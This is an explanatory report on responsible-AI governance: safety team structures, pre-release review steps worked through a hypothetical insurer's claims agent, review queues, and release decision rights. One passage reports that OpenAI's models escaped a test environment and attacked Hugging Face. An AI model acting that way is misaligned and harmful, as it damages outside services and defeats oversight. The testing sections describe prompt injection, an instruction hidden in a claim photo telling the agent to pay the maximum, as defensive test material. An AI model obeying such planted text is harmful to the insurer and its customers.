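Headcount is the simplest measure of safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. This is one former employee's count, and it leaves out staff who worked on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo also described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit, and said some of those who stayed had been allowed to continue similar projects on other teams. OpenAI replied that it was proud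 of its safety record. A better measure would compare staffing for the same tasks before and after a reorganisation, including new hires and the share of each person's time spent on safety.

Compute matters because many safety experiments are impossible without it. Both the amount of compute a company gives to safety and its share of the company's total are worth measuring. If a company doubles its safety compute while tripling its training compute, its safety researchers can run more experiments but may still fall behind the models they study. Superalignment also shows an advantage of a separate team. OpenAI had made its promise to a particular group, so people could notice when it apparently broke that promise.

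Access to decisions is harder to measure from outside. A company could record when specialists first see a design, whether they attend the meeting that sets the launch date, and how long they have with the final model. OpenAI reportedly gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to Meyer. Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness all still existed when OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, so having three named teams did not secure a long testing period.

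The most telling evidence is what a company does with its safety findings. For each serious problem, it can record whether it fixed the fault, delayed the release or accepted the risk, and who decided. TNW reported that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. So the company could still act on a finding after the July changes, although it had not said who made the decision. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen early signs before the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI tools, but that the significance of those signs was not apparent to the leaders of the first response in July.

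The evidence that OpenAI reduced its long-term safety research in 2024 is fairly good. A former insider reported that nearly half the staff had left, and the main team reportedly had not received its compute. The 2026 changes are harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics, and a former leader of safety teams, among that summer's departures. But Gizmodo, in an otherwise mocking article, found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

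Frequent reorganisation can do damage even when nobody loses a job. Specialists rely on knowing which engineer to ask and which manager will listen, and interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) suggest that repeated changes make those relationships hard to maintain. A company that moves its safety staff every year may therefore get the disadvantages of both separate and embedded teams.

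### Mixed designs

The most promising compromise is a stricter form of hub-and-spoke, in which specialists work in product and research teams but the central function controls their careers. The arrangement has to be specific to work:

- The central function hires the specialists and pays them from its own budget. The product lead agrees their day-to-day tasks but cannot reassign them to ordinary engineering without the central manager's consent.
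- The central manager decides their pay and promotion after asking the product lead for comments.
- Specialists send serious findings to both managers at once, so that neither can hold one back.
- They move to another product after a year or two, before they become too attached to the one they are checking.

The appraisal is the weak point, because a central manager who rarely sees a specialist's work may accept the product lead's opinion of it, leaving the product lead in control of the promotion. One remedy is for another specialist to read a sample of the person's findings each year and judge whether they were sound. This takes time, and having two managers can mean conflicting instructions. It is also impractical for a company with only two or three specialists.

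Companies can also divide the work by task. Embedded specialists help design safeguards, and a separate team tests whether the safeguards work. The testers should not have helped build what they test, because people are poor judges of their own work. A third group can make the final recommendation, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises the company's leaders on severe risks.

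OpenAI's structure, as the company described it in August 2026, has elements of a mixed design because specialists in different risks share a manager whose job is safety. Under the July merger, however, that manager reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for research. An executive in that position can move researchers to a safety problem within days. But she also has to settle any conflict between safety and the research schedule herself, and the safety staff have no separate way to reach the leaders above her unless the company creates one.

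A company whose products mainly risk everyday harms, which it can often correct after release, should probably embed most of its safety specialists in product and research teams, and its central safety team can be small. A frontier developer also needs embedded staff, but a separate team should test its models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. That team should have a protected budget and a manager who is not responsible for the launch, because the pressure to find a model acceptable is greatest just before its release.

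## How a project is reviewed before release

A company needs a procedure that brings projects to its responsible AI specialists while there is still time to make changes. Companies name and group the steps differently, but a full release review has about eight. An early step assigns the project a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets.

Suppose a home insurer is building an AI agent to handle claims for storm damage. The agent reads the customer's account and photographs, checks them against the policy and asks for anything missing. The team wants it to pay or refuse claims of up to £1,000 by itself, and to send larger ones to a human claims handler with a recommendation.

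| Step | Input | Person responsible | Output | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Short description of the agent, its data and its users | Product manager | Entry in the company's list of AI projects, named reviewer | Team registers just before launch or leaves out a planned feature |
| Risk tier | Answers to factual questions | Local reviewer | Tier and list of required checks | Team words its answers to get a lighter review |
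| Impact assessment | Design, and what claims staff know about customers | Product manager | Possible harms, each with a safeguard and a test | Team copies generic harms from an earlier form |
| Testing | Working version and list of harms | Test lead who did not build the agent | Results against pass marks set in advance | Team tests the model but not the finished product |
| Specialist review | Complete file | Head of responsible AI, with privacy, security and legal staff | Written findings and required changes | Specialists see the project after the company has announced a launch date |
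| Decision | Findings and the product team's reply | Named executive | Approval, conditional approval, delay or refusal, with reasons | Nobody checks the conditions |
| Release | Approval, and proof that the team has met any pre-launch conditions | Engineering lead | Limited launch with a way to switch the agent off | Pilot grows without a fresh decision |
| Monitoring and re-review | Logs, complaints and reversed decisions | Product manager | Fixes, incident reports, new review after major changes | Agent changes but its file does not |

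### From registration to a list of harms

Registration matters because reviewers cannot examine a project they don't know about. According to *Responsible AI*, the engineering team at Microsoft registers a new system during the design phase, describing it and naming the champion who should review it. Some details, such as a plan to publish the system outside the company, trigger extra requirements.

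The risk tier depends heavily on how the company words its questions. The insurer's team may simply reassure itself if asked "Is this product high-risk?", but someone can check its answer to "Can the agent refuse a claim before a person has read it?" Microsoft has moved towards asking staff a small set of factual questions. The system then sends them the relevant requirements, with quality checks on the results.

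Microsoft's most demanding review is for Sensitive Uses. A project needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The claims agent would probably qualify if it could refuse claims, because a family with a hole in the roof may have no other way to pay for repairs. The case is weaker if the agent can only pay claims. The team could therefore legitimately lower the project's review tier by removing the agent's power to refuse. It would be dishonest to lower the tier by calling refusals "recommendations" while knowing that busy handlers will accept them without reading them.

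In the impact assessment, the team needs to describe harms precisely enough for someone to test them. "The agent may be biased" is too vague to test. A more useful entry would be that the agent may misunderstand what customers with limited English tell it and keep asking them for documents until they give up. Microsoft's Copilot Health, an assistant for medical questions, went through this step as part of a Sensitive Uses review. The product team realised that someone asking about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team therefore designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions.

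### Testing and specialist review

The insurer can run its agent on 2,000 old storm claims and compare the results with what human handlers decided. But if the handlers were harsher on claims from certain postcodes, an agent that copies them perfectly will pass this test. The testers therefore also need pairs of claims that differ only in the address or the quality of the English. They should also submit a photograph containing a hidden instruction to pay the maximum, an attack known as prompt injection. Microsoft's reviewers identified prompt injection as a key risk for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers.

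The testers should repeat a test after the team adds a safeguard, to check whether the safeguard works. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives an example from Phi-4, a small model that accepts speech. In 27% of test prompts, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or region of origin, from the speaker's voice. Instructing the model not to do so cut the rate to 0.4% in a second test.

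Microsoft's last and most thorough review stage is the release assessment. The product team documents the data, the possible harms and the safeguards, and experts in responsible AI, security and privacy examine any project that uses generative AI or involves a sensitive use. The Sensitive Uses team, which includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists, often sets requirements that go beyond the company's general rules.

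Reviewers can draw on earlier cases. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older face recognition case, in which a champion gathered the facts and looked for guidance from similar cases. A champion who found none, or who needed more expertise, would take the case to a working group on sensitive uses. Precedents save time and make decisions more consistent, as long as the cases are alike. For example, a ruling on a tool that drafts letters to claimants should not settle the case of an agent that pays them.

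### Conditions, release and re-review

Suppose the specialists find that the claims agent is good at calculating payments but poor at telling storm damage from neglect. The executive could let it pay small claims but not refuse any, and give the team until 30 April to retest it on accounts of damage from customers with limited English. The decision should also set out what happens if the team misses the date. For example, the agent might go back to only making recommendations.

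A limited release can help the company find faults that the tests missed. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The insurer could start in one region, with a handler checking every payment before it goes out. It should choose the period carefully, because a pilot in a calm May would reveal little about how the agent handles 4,000 claims in the week after a November storm.

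After release, the product manager tracks complaints and how often handlers reverse the agent's decisions. Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, teams had to check at least once a year whether a system had become a sensitive use. An annual check is a sensible minimum but too infrequent for an agent that may change every month. The insurer should also reopen the review whenever the team replaces the underlying model, raises the payment limit or adds a new type of claim.

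### Microsoft's review figures

Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or about nine a week. Over 30% concerned AI agents or other systems acting with some autonomy, and nearly 30% concerned custom systems for particular customers. It also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products or features in the same period, or about 48 a week. It had just over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024.

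These figures show that the procedure handles a large volume of work, but the growth is hard to interpret. Microsoft may have built more products or sent a larger share of them to review. It also describes the 2,500 as completed reviews in one passage and as cases that staff submitted "to receive guidance" in another, which may not be quite the same thing.

A bigger problem is that such counts leave out what the reviews achieved. Two companies that each review 450 projects can publish the same number, even if one approves them all unchanged while the other makes 200 teams add safeguards, delays 30 launches and refuses ten projects. The counts also leave out projects that should have been reviewed but weren't.

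A low number of refusals would need some explanation, because reviewers may approve everything or teams may have learned to drop bad ideas before submitting them. It would help if companies published how many projects reviewers substantially changed, how long the typical delay was, how many projects were refused or withdrawn, and how many later incidents involved products that had passed review.

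Published cases show that Microsoft's reviews can lead it to refuse a customer or change a product. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling the use "premature". More recently, the team behind an image generator made its child-safety filter stricter after testing, knowing that it would block some harmless pictures. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from them how often a review changes anything.

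### Algorithm review boards

Many organisations give some or all of this work to a committee, which researchers often call an algorithm review board. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) gave the first detailed account of such boards in practice in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked at organisations with such a board, including all four in healthcare.

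Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and the other three could only advise. Some examined every algorithm, while others read only the documentation or waited for developers to ask for a review. Most relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main jobs came first. At one financial firm, low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year for an algorithm meant to work with electronic health records.

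Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody could say what level would count as success. Two people wanted to count the mistakes that review caught, which would be much more informative. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they base this on practitioners' opinions, not on a comparison of harms. They also sought interviewees likely to take part in responsible AI work, who may think better of it than their colleagues do.

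The interviews are more useful on the conditions that help a board. Ten interviewees said that AI governance should be part of the organisation's existing bodies or methods. Our insurer, for instance, probably has a committee that approves its pricing models, and adding an AI specialist to it may work better than creating a new board that nobody knows. Thirteen mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and enforcement was a particular problem where a board could not block a project.

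### "Minimum viable ethics"

A review can find a fault without changing the product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 AI ethics staff in the United States, who worked or had recently worked at eight technology companies. The companies with more mature programmes had formal release procedures with several checkpoints, but product teams usually made the final decision. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

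Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. In one dispute about a generative AI product, they wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it saw as a selling point, and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Product teams also preferred quick fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other company systems.

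Reviewers often agreed to let longer repairs wait for a later release, which can be reasonable when the fault is minor and the repair takes months. But by then the product team has new features to build, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics work outside the team's formal goals was likely to be put off repeatedly.

Ethics staff were most successful when they could argue that a change was legally necessary or would improve the product for many users. The result was the "minimum viable ethics" of the title, which deals with legal risks and obvious defects but little else. At the insurer, a lawyer could probably force a change if the agent discriminated against a protected group. It would be harder to get three weeks of engineering time to help a few hundred customers who find the agent exhausting.

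The study interviewed only people in ethics work, and product managers might describe the same disputes as sensible compromises. Several of the ethics staff thought product managers should make the final decision. Both sets of interviews date from 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law and AI agents were common, so they are better evidence of how early reviews failed than of how often reviews fail now.

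### Bringing in the people who build the product

Reviewers may get better information, and less resistance, if developers help decide how to meet the rules. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tested this at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training and support. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. In small groups, they recorded what the company already did and suggested how to meet each requirement. The whole group then ranked the suggestions by effort and likely impact.

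Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires logs of what a system does, and the engineers wanted them to trace faults that customers reported. The company already met other requirements, such as telling users they were dealing with AI. But the developers saw formal risk management and technical documentation as a lot of work with little benefit to anyone except auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest that people take a requirement seriously when they think it helps users or themselves, and treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only outside auditors.

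The company turned the resulting actions into tickets in the software it used for all its development work, and the researchers followed progress for eight weeks. This is a small study of one willing company, and its lead author was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have held back criticism. Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time. The study did not measure whether the products became safer.

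Still, it plausibly explains why some forms get careless answers, and the remedy takes little effort. The insurer could ask its engineers and claims handlers to write the list of harms together before a specialist edits it. It could also explain that the technical file is for the handler who will have to answer a customer's complaint six months later.

### How review turns into form-filling

In the first year, the insurer's reviewer reads every impact assessment and sends half of them back. By the third year she has 60 on her desk. Product teams know which answers she accepts, so they copy the last form that passed or ask a chatbot to write something similar. Managers truthfully report that every project has a completed assessment, even though nobody has thought about the products.

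Four details make this harder, although no one seems to have tested them in a controlled study. Each leaves something another person can check later.

If the project's file names one person, such as the product manager, as responsible for monitoring complaints, rather than "the claims team", the auditor knows whom to ask and the company knows it must find a replacement when that person changes jobs.

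Recording the reasons for a decision lets people see when it is out of date. Under Microsoft's rules for using other companies' AI applications, teams should, where the risks warrant it, record any remaining risk and why they are going ahead. The insurer's executive might write that the agent can pay small claims because it overpaid in only 1% of tests and the company can absorb the loss. If the rate later reaches 6%, anyone reading the file can see that the reason no longer holds.

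Conditions set by reviewers need deadlines and should be tracked in the same system as engineers' other tasks. Otherwise a condition such as "improve performance for customers with limited English" can stay open for years. One financial firm in Hadley and colleagues' study judged its board partly by the number of overdue findings. This is a better measure than the number of completed reviews, because it rises when teams ignore what the reviewers found.

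The company should also keep a record of exceptions. If a severe storm is coming, the insurer may want to release the agent before testing is complete. The record should state who approved the exception, why, and when it expires. One exception may be sensible, but if there are ten in three months, the rule is probably unrealistic or executives are ignoring it.

People can fill in these fields carelessly too, for example by giving "business need" as the reason for every exception. Someone outside the product team, such as an internal auditor, should therefore pick a few files at random each quarter and trace one harm through each. For the claims agent, the auditor could choose the risk to customers with limited English, then ask to see the test, the result and what the team changed in response.

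## How review can keep pace with product development

In a busy review programme, projects spend most of their review time waiting for a reviewer. A specialist may need only half a day to assess a project that has been in her inbox for a fortnight, so she would barely shorten the delay by reading faster. A company that wants quicker decisions has to look at how many projects reach her and which of them need a specialist.

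### Why queues grow so quickly

Suppose the home insurer's review team can complete 10 reviews a week. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is:

1 ÷ (reviews the team can complete each week − projects that arrive each week)

| Situation | Capacity per week | Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some slack | 10 | 8 | 0.5 weeks |
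| Little slack | 10 | 9 | 1 week |
| Almost no slack | 10 | 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| Half the projects take a fast track | 10 | 4.75 | 0.19 weeks |
| The same, but the remaining reviews take 50% longer | 6.67 | 4.75 | 0.52 weeks |
| No fast track, but one extra review a week | 11 | 9.5 | 0.67 weeks |

The average wait doubles when arrivals rise from 8 to 9 projects a week, and doubles again at 9.5. The team can clear the backlog from a busy week only in the spare time it has in quieter weeks, and at 9.5 arrivals it has almost none. Leaving reviewers idle for a fifth of the week keeps the wait much shorter, although a finance director may take it as a sign that the team is overstaffed.

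Sending half of the 9.5 projects down a fast track would cut the average decision time for the rest to about one working day if they took no longer to review than the old average. But the fast track takes the easy projects and leaves the hard ones. If those take 50% longer to review than the old average, a decision takes about half a week, which is still a quarter of the original time.

The model assumes that projects arrive at random, that review times vary a lot, and that one team takes projects in order from a single queue. Real arrivals often cause longer waits than random ones would, because product teams tend to submit together before a launch event or the end of a quarter. But review times can be more regular than the model assumes. If every review took the same time, the two-week average would fall to just over one week, which is a good argument for standard forms.

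AI can increase the number of projects that need review faster than a company can hire reviewers. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse faulty changes. Few code changes need a responsible AI review, but a similar increase in projects that do could overwhelm a review team. If a team receives 5 projects a week and can review 10, its backlog will keep growing once the number it receives more than doubles.

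### When a review is worth the delay

As a rough rule, a review is worth doing if:

chance of harm × chance that review catches it × size of harm > cost of delay × time

Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a review would catch the fault half the time. The review is worth 2% × 50% × $10 million, or $100,000. If each week of delay costs $40,000, a two-week review costs $80,000 and is just worth it. For a product with a 0.1% chance of the same harm, the review is worth only $5,000, so the company should use a quicker check.

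Reducing the wait for review lets a company justify reviewing more of its products. A review that takes two weeks is worth doing only if the chance of harm is above 1.6%, but that threshold falls to 0.4% if the review takes half a week.

The inputs are rough, and the product manager who estimates the cost of delay has a reason to exaggerate it. Sales delayed by a month are often not lost. The benefit of review can be exaggerated too, because catching a fault is worth nothing if the company releases the product unchanged.

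The rule also fails when other people bear the harm. If customers would lose $10 million but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million in compensation, a manager who counts only the company's losses will value the review at $10,000 and skip it. Counting everyone's losses fixes this, as long as it includes the losses of people harmed by a delay, such as patients waiting for a better diagnostic tool.

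The formula works less well for catastrophic and irreversible harms. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion loss the same weight as a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. A large company can survive the smaller loss, compensate the victims and correct the product, but the larger loss could bankrupt it and leave most victims with nothing, and no payment can reverse deaths. The probability is also close to a guess, and if the true figure is one in ten thousand, the review is worth a hundred times as much. For these risks, it is more sensible to set a condition that the model must meet whatever the delay costs, as frontier safety frameworks are supposed to do.

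### What software companies learned about outside approval

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team, to approve updates to important software. Researchers have studied this practice more than release reviews for AI. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years from over 2,000 organisations. According to a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, external approval was correlated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

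DORA, the research programme led by Forsgren and now part of Google Cloud, studied the question again in *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It suggested that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers, so a company may benefit just from explaining its existing process better.

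The 2.6 figure is less impressive than it looks because DORA's measure of performance includes the time a change takes to reach users, which outside approval lengthens almost by definition. The finding on failures is more informative, but it comes from a survey taken at one point in time. Companies often add approvals after a bad failure, as DORA acknowledges, so failures may have caused the approvals. The respondents came largely through the researchers' and sponsors' networks. Martin Fowler, a software developer, cautioned in a foreword to *Accelerate* that surveys capture subjective perceptions, and said he would like other teams to confirm the results by different methods.

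Later DORA work has not clearly confirmed the 2019 findings. *Survey Questions* (2024) covered how long approval took but not who gave it. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still cites the 2019 research.

Newer findings also complicate a central claim of the book, that speed and stability go together. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes it less stable. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that in DORA's 2026 model of the return on AI, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. At those rates, a company that also doubled its changes from 100 to 200 a month would go from 5 failures a month to 12.

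Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms manage updates to their systems in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). Change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA examined from 2019, and boards at some firms had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Yet 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The boards were not stopping many bad changes, though they may have improved some changes before approving them.

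However, the FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog. In a separate survey by the consultancy Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, sending every change to a board had no correlation with failure rates, while effective change management was strongly correlated with keeping services available. Together, these results are fairly good evidence against sending every change to a committee, but weak evidence against outside review of the riskiest changes.

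### How far this applies to AI

Engineers usually notice a failed software update quickly because the website stops working, and they restore the previous version. But the insurer's claims agent could wear down customers with limited English for a year while every technical dashboard looked normal. DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades the service and needs repair, so this harm would probably never enter its figures. Harm from an AI system may also be impossible to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies after the developer withdraws the model.

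Peer review also works differently. A colleague on the same team is well placed to spot a bug, but may share the team's deadline and its mistaken ideas about customers. The software studies support small changes, automated tests and clear procedures, but they give little reason to let a team approve its own high-risk AI product. Even for ordinary software, DORA recommends that someone other than the author approve each change, that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny, and that boards have a role in business decisions that trade speed against risk.

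### Sorting projects by risk

Risk tiers are the most direct way to shorten the queue. The insurer might use three, with time limits that it adjusts once it knows how long good reviews take:

| Tier | Example | Review | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tool that helps staff find policy documents | Automatic checks, with some files read later | Same day | Team may release |
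| Medium | Tool that drafts letters to claimants | Local reviewer | Five working days | Central team takes over |
| High | Agent that can refuse claims | Central specialists and independent testing | Three weeks | Named executive steps in, but the product stays on hold |

One answer that indicates a serious risk should be enough to put a project in the top tier. If the insurer averages scores instead, a system with the power to refuse claims could end up in a lower tier because it scores well on security and documentation. Any reviewer should be able to raise a project's tier, but only the central team should be able to lower it.

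Someone also has to check the fast track. Suppose it takes about 250 projects a year and five of them (2%) belong in a higher tier. Checking a random one in 20 files would find one of those five about every four years. Checking one in five would find about one a year but require 50 extra readings. A small random sample works better when combined with targeted checks, for example on products that draw complaints or teams whose answers changed just before submission.

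Tiers can also determine which rules apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten Responsible AI Standard with core requirements for every project and further ones for particular situations. Some of its strictest measures apply to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. The Standard treats models, platform services and applications separately, which should make it easier for a team to reuse colleagues' earlier assessment of a model.

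Pre-approved components can also save reviewers time. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared library at Meta that applies privacy controls at the point where software accesses data. When many products use one well-tested control, reviewers can confirm that a team has installed it correctly and spend their time on what is new. But a fault in a shared component affects every product that uses it. Approval should also be limited to a stated use, because a filter that works for adults' questions about recipes may fail with teenagers asking about diets.

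Shared testing tools save time in a similar way. Microsoft's RAMPART turns the findings of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, into tests that engineers can repeat. If the insurer's testers tricked an agent with instructions hidden in a photograph, engineers could try the same attack on every later version without waiting for a specialist. But repeated tests mostly catch known faults, and developers may learn to pass them without solving the underlying problem, so the red team still has to look for new faults.

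### Deadlines, early advice and staged release

Time limits for reviewers make launches easier to plan, but they don't increase the number of projects a team can review properly. If 12 projects a week reach a team that can handle 10, a five-day limit will make the reviewers skim. When a review reaches the limit, another reviewer should therefore step in to help, and in the top tier a lack of response should never count as approval. The time limit also needs a clear start, such as the day the product team submits a complete file. Otherwise, reviewers can restart it by asking for one more document.

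Early advice adds capacity because a well-prepared project takes less time to review. In the table of queues, one more review a week cut the average time from two weeks to less than five days. The insurer could hold a weekly hour when any team can bring a rough design without filling in a form. A short note of the advice would stop the final reviewer from contradicting it without explanation. The adviser should not be the only person who later judges a high-risk design.

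The insurer could also widen its pilot in stages, from 1% of customers to 10% and then to everyone, with rules written beforehand for when to stop. The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm. If a fault seriously affects one customer in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The trial would need about 30,000 customers to raise that chance to 95%.

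Some harms also take longer to appear than any reasonable trial would last. A chatbot that gradually makes lonely users more dependent on it could look excellent after two weeks. A staged release cannot replace testing before release when the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta used to have people assess almost every new feature for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and approve it before it could reach billions of users. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). According to internal documents, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements. People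 would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who uses a product and in what context. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic, saying that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks on it.

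Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, saying in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people wrote the rules that the system applied, such as those for deleting data. The system would send anything it flagged, or that the rules did not cover, to a person.

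This dispute is partly about what counts as a decision. Little is lost if software applies a clear deletion rule that a privacy lawyer wrote. The bigger worry is a risk that nobody wrote a rule for, because the system can pass it to a person only if the team's answers reveal it. NPR also reported that product teams would decide whether to ask for a human review. That seems the weakest part of the design, since the people with the most to gain from a quick launch would control access to the reviewers. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* also cites a report from The Information that privacy teams might lose authority to delay launches.

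Meta cut more than 100 risk staff in October 2025, according to *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025). AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review "high or novel risk" products. By March 2026 the company had expanded privacy review into a broader programme with AI at its core. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), by Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy and compliance, describes software that fills in forms, finds relevant requirements and scans for problems while engineers write code. Protti wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy. That sounds more cautious than an instant decision with a later audit, but he also wanted manual processes to become the fallback.

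Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, so some automation was probably unavoidable. At that scale, even a small error rate matters. If the company automated 90% of 20,000 reviews and missed a significant risk in 1% of the automated ones, it would release 180 products or changes with risks it had not noticed. Protti claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for errors or incidents. Meta could publish how often its auditors overturn automated decisions. It could also compare incidents in the European Union, where its Irish headquarters was to keep control of decisions, with those elsewhere, although differences in laws and products would complicate the comparison.

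### Does responsible AI work help or hinder innovation?

Executives who run these programmes tend to say the programmes help. Protti wrote that AI-powered review lets companies innovate with more confidence, and Microsoft calls confidence in AI systems a prerequisite for their wide adoption. Both companies have an interest in this view, and Microsoft also sells tools for governing AI. But most of the developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's workshop thought that governance competed with product quality for time. These are opinions, and neither the executives nor the developers had compared similar projects with and without review.

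The nearest measured evidence concerns software quality. *Accelerate* includes a case study of the Dutch bank ING, where senior leaders wanted one manager's teams to become twice as effective. He told his teams, "If the quality isn't there, don't release. I'll cover your back." He later said they sometimes took longer than others to reach their targets but usually stayed there, while many of the others slipped back. His account plausibly explains how caution can save time, but it is self-reported and concerns ordinary software.

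Larger studies have trouble measuring innovation. In 2024 DORA asked people whether they agreed that their team had "delivered innovative solutions", which is also a measure of opinion. Counting output is no more reliable. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged code changes but no improvement in organisations' overall delivery. Likewise, a review process could reduce the number of launches without reducing the number of useful products, or discourage people from submitting good ideas, which would then go uncounted.

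Comparing companies is also misleading, because rich and successful ones can afford larger responsible AI teams. A company could learn more by randomly assigning its medium-risk projects to two review routes, then comparing the time to release, later incidents and how many features customers still use a year later. An insurer with five such projects a week would have about 65 in each group after six months. The groups would be big enough to detect a large difference in release time, but far too small to compare rare harms.

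## Who can stop a release, and who checks that decision

A review ends with someone deciding whether to release the product. A company that has not settled who makes that decision tends to discover the problem during a dispute, when the product manager has taken as advice what the safety specialist meant as a refusal.

### Four kinds of decision right

At the home insurer, the head of claims wants to launch the claims agent on Monday, but the head of responsible AI thinks it still confuses storm damage with neglect. Whether it launches on Monday depends on what authority she has over the release.

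If the reviewer can only advise, she records her objection and the head of claims may launch the AI agent anyway. If the company requires her sign-off, the agent can't launch until she approves it, even if she is just away on holiday. If she has a veto, the agent launches on Monday unless she objects by Friday. In the fourth arrangement, she has a veto, but the chief executive can override it by signing a statement of the risk and the reasons for accepting it, with a copy to the board.

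| Right | Effect on speed | Who takes the blame for harm | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Almost no delay | The executive, who may say the warning was vague | Executives stop reading the advice |
| Required sign-off | Every project waits, including the safe ones | The signer and the executive | Signers ask for needless tests, or sign without reading |
| Veto | Only disputed projects wait | Mostly the veto holder, who also takes the blame for lost sales | The holder saves it for one big dispute and lets smaller faults pass |
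| Veto with written override | Disputed projects wait, usually for a few days | Whoever signed the override | Overrides become routine |

Each additional required sign-off makes a delay more likely. If a launch needs five sign-offs and each signer has a 90% chance of finishing on time, all five will finish on time in 59% of cases, assuming their delays are unrelated. With ten signers, the figure is 35%.

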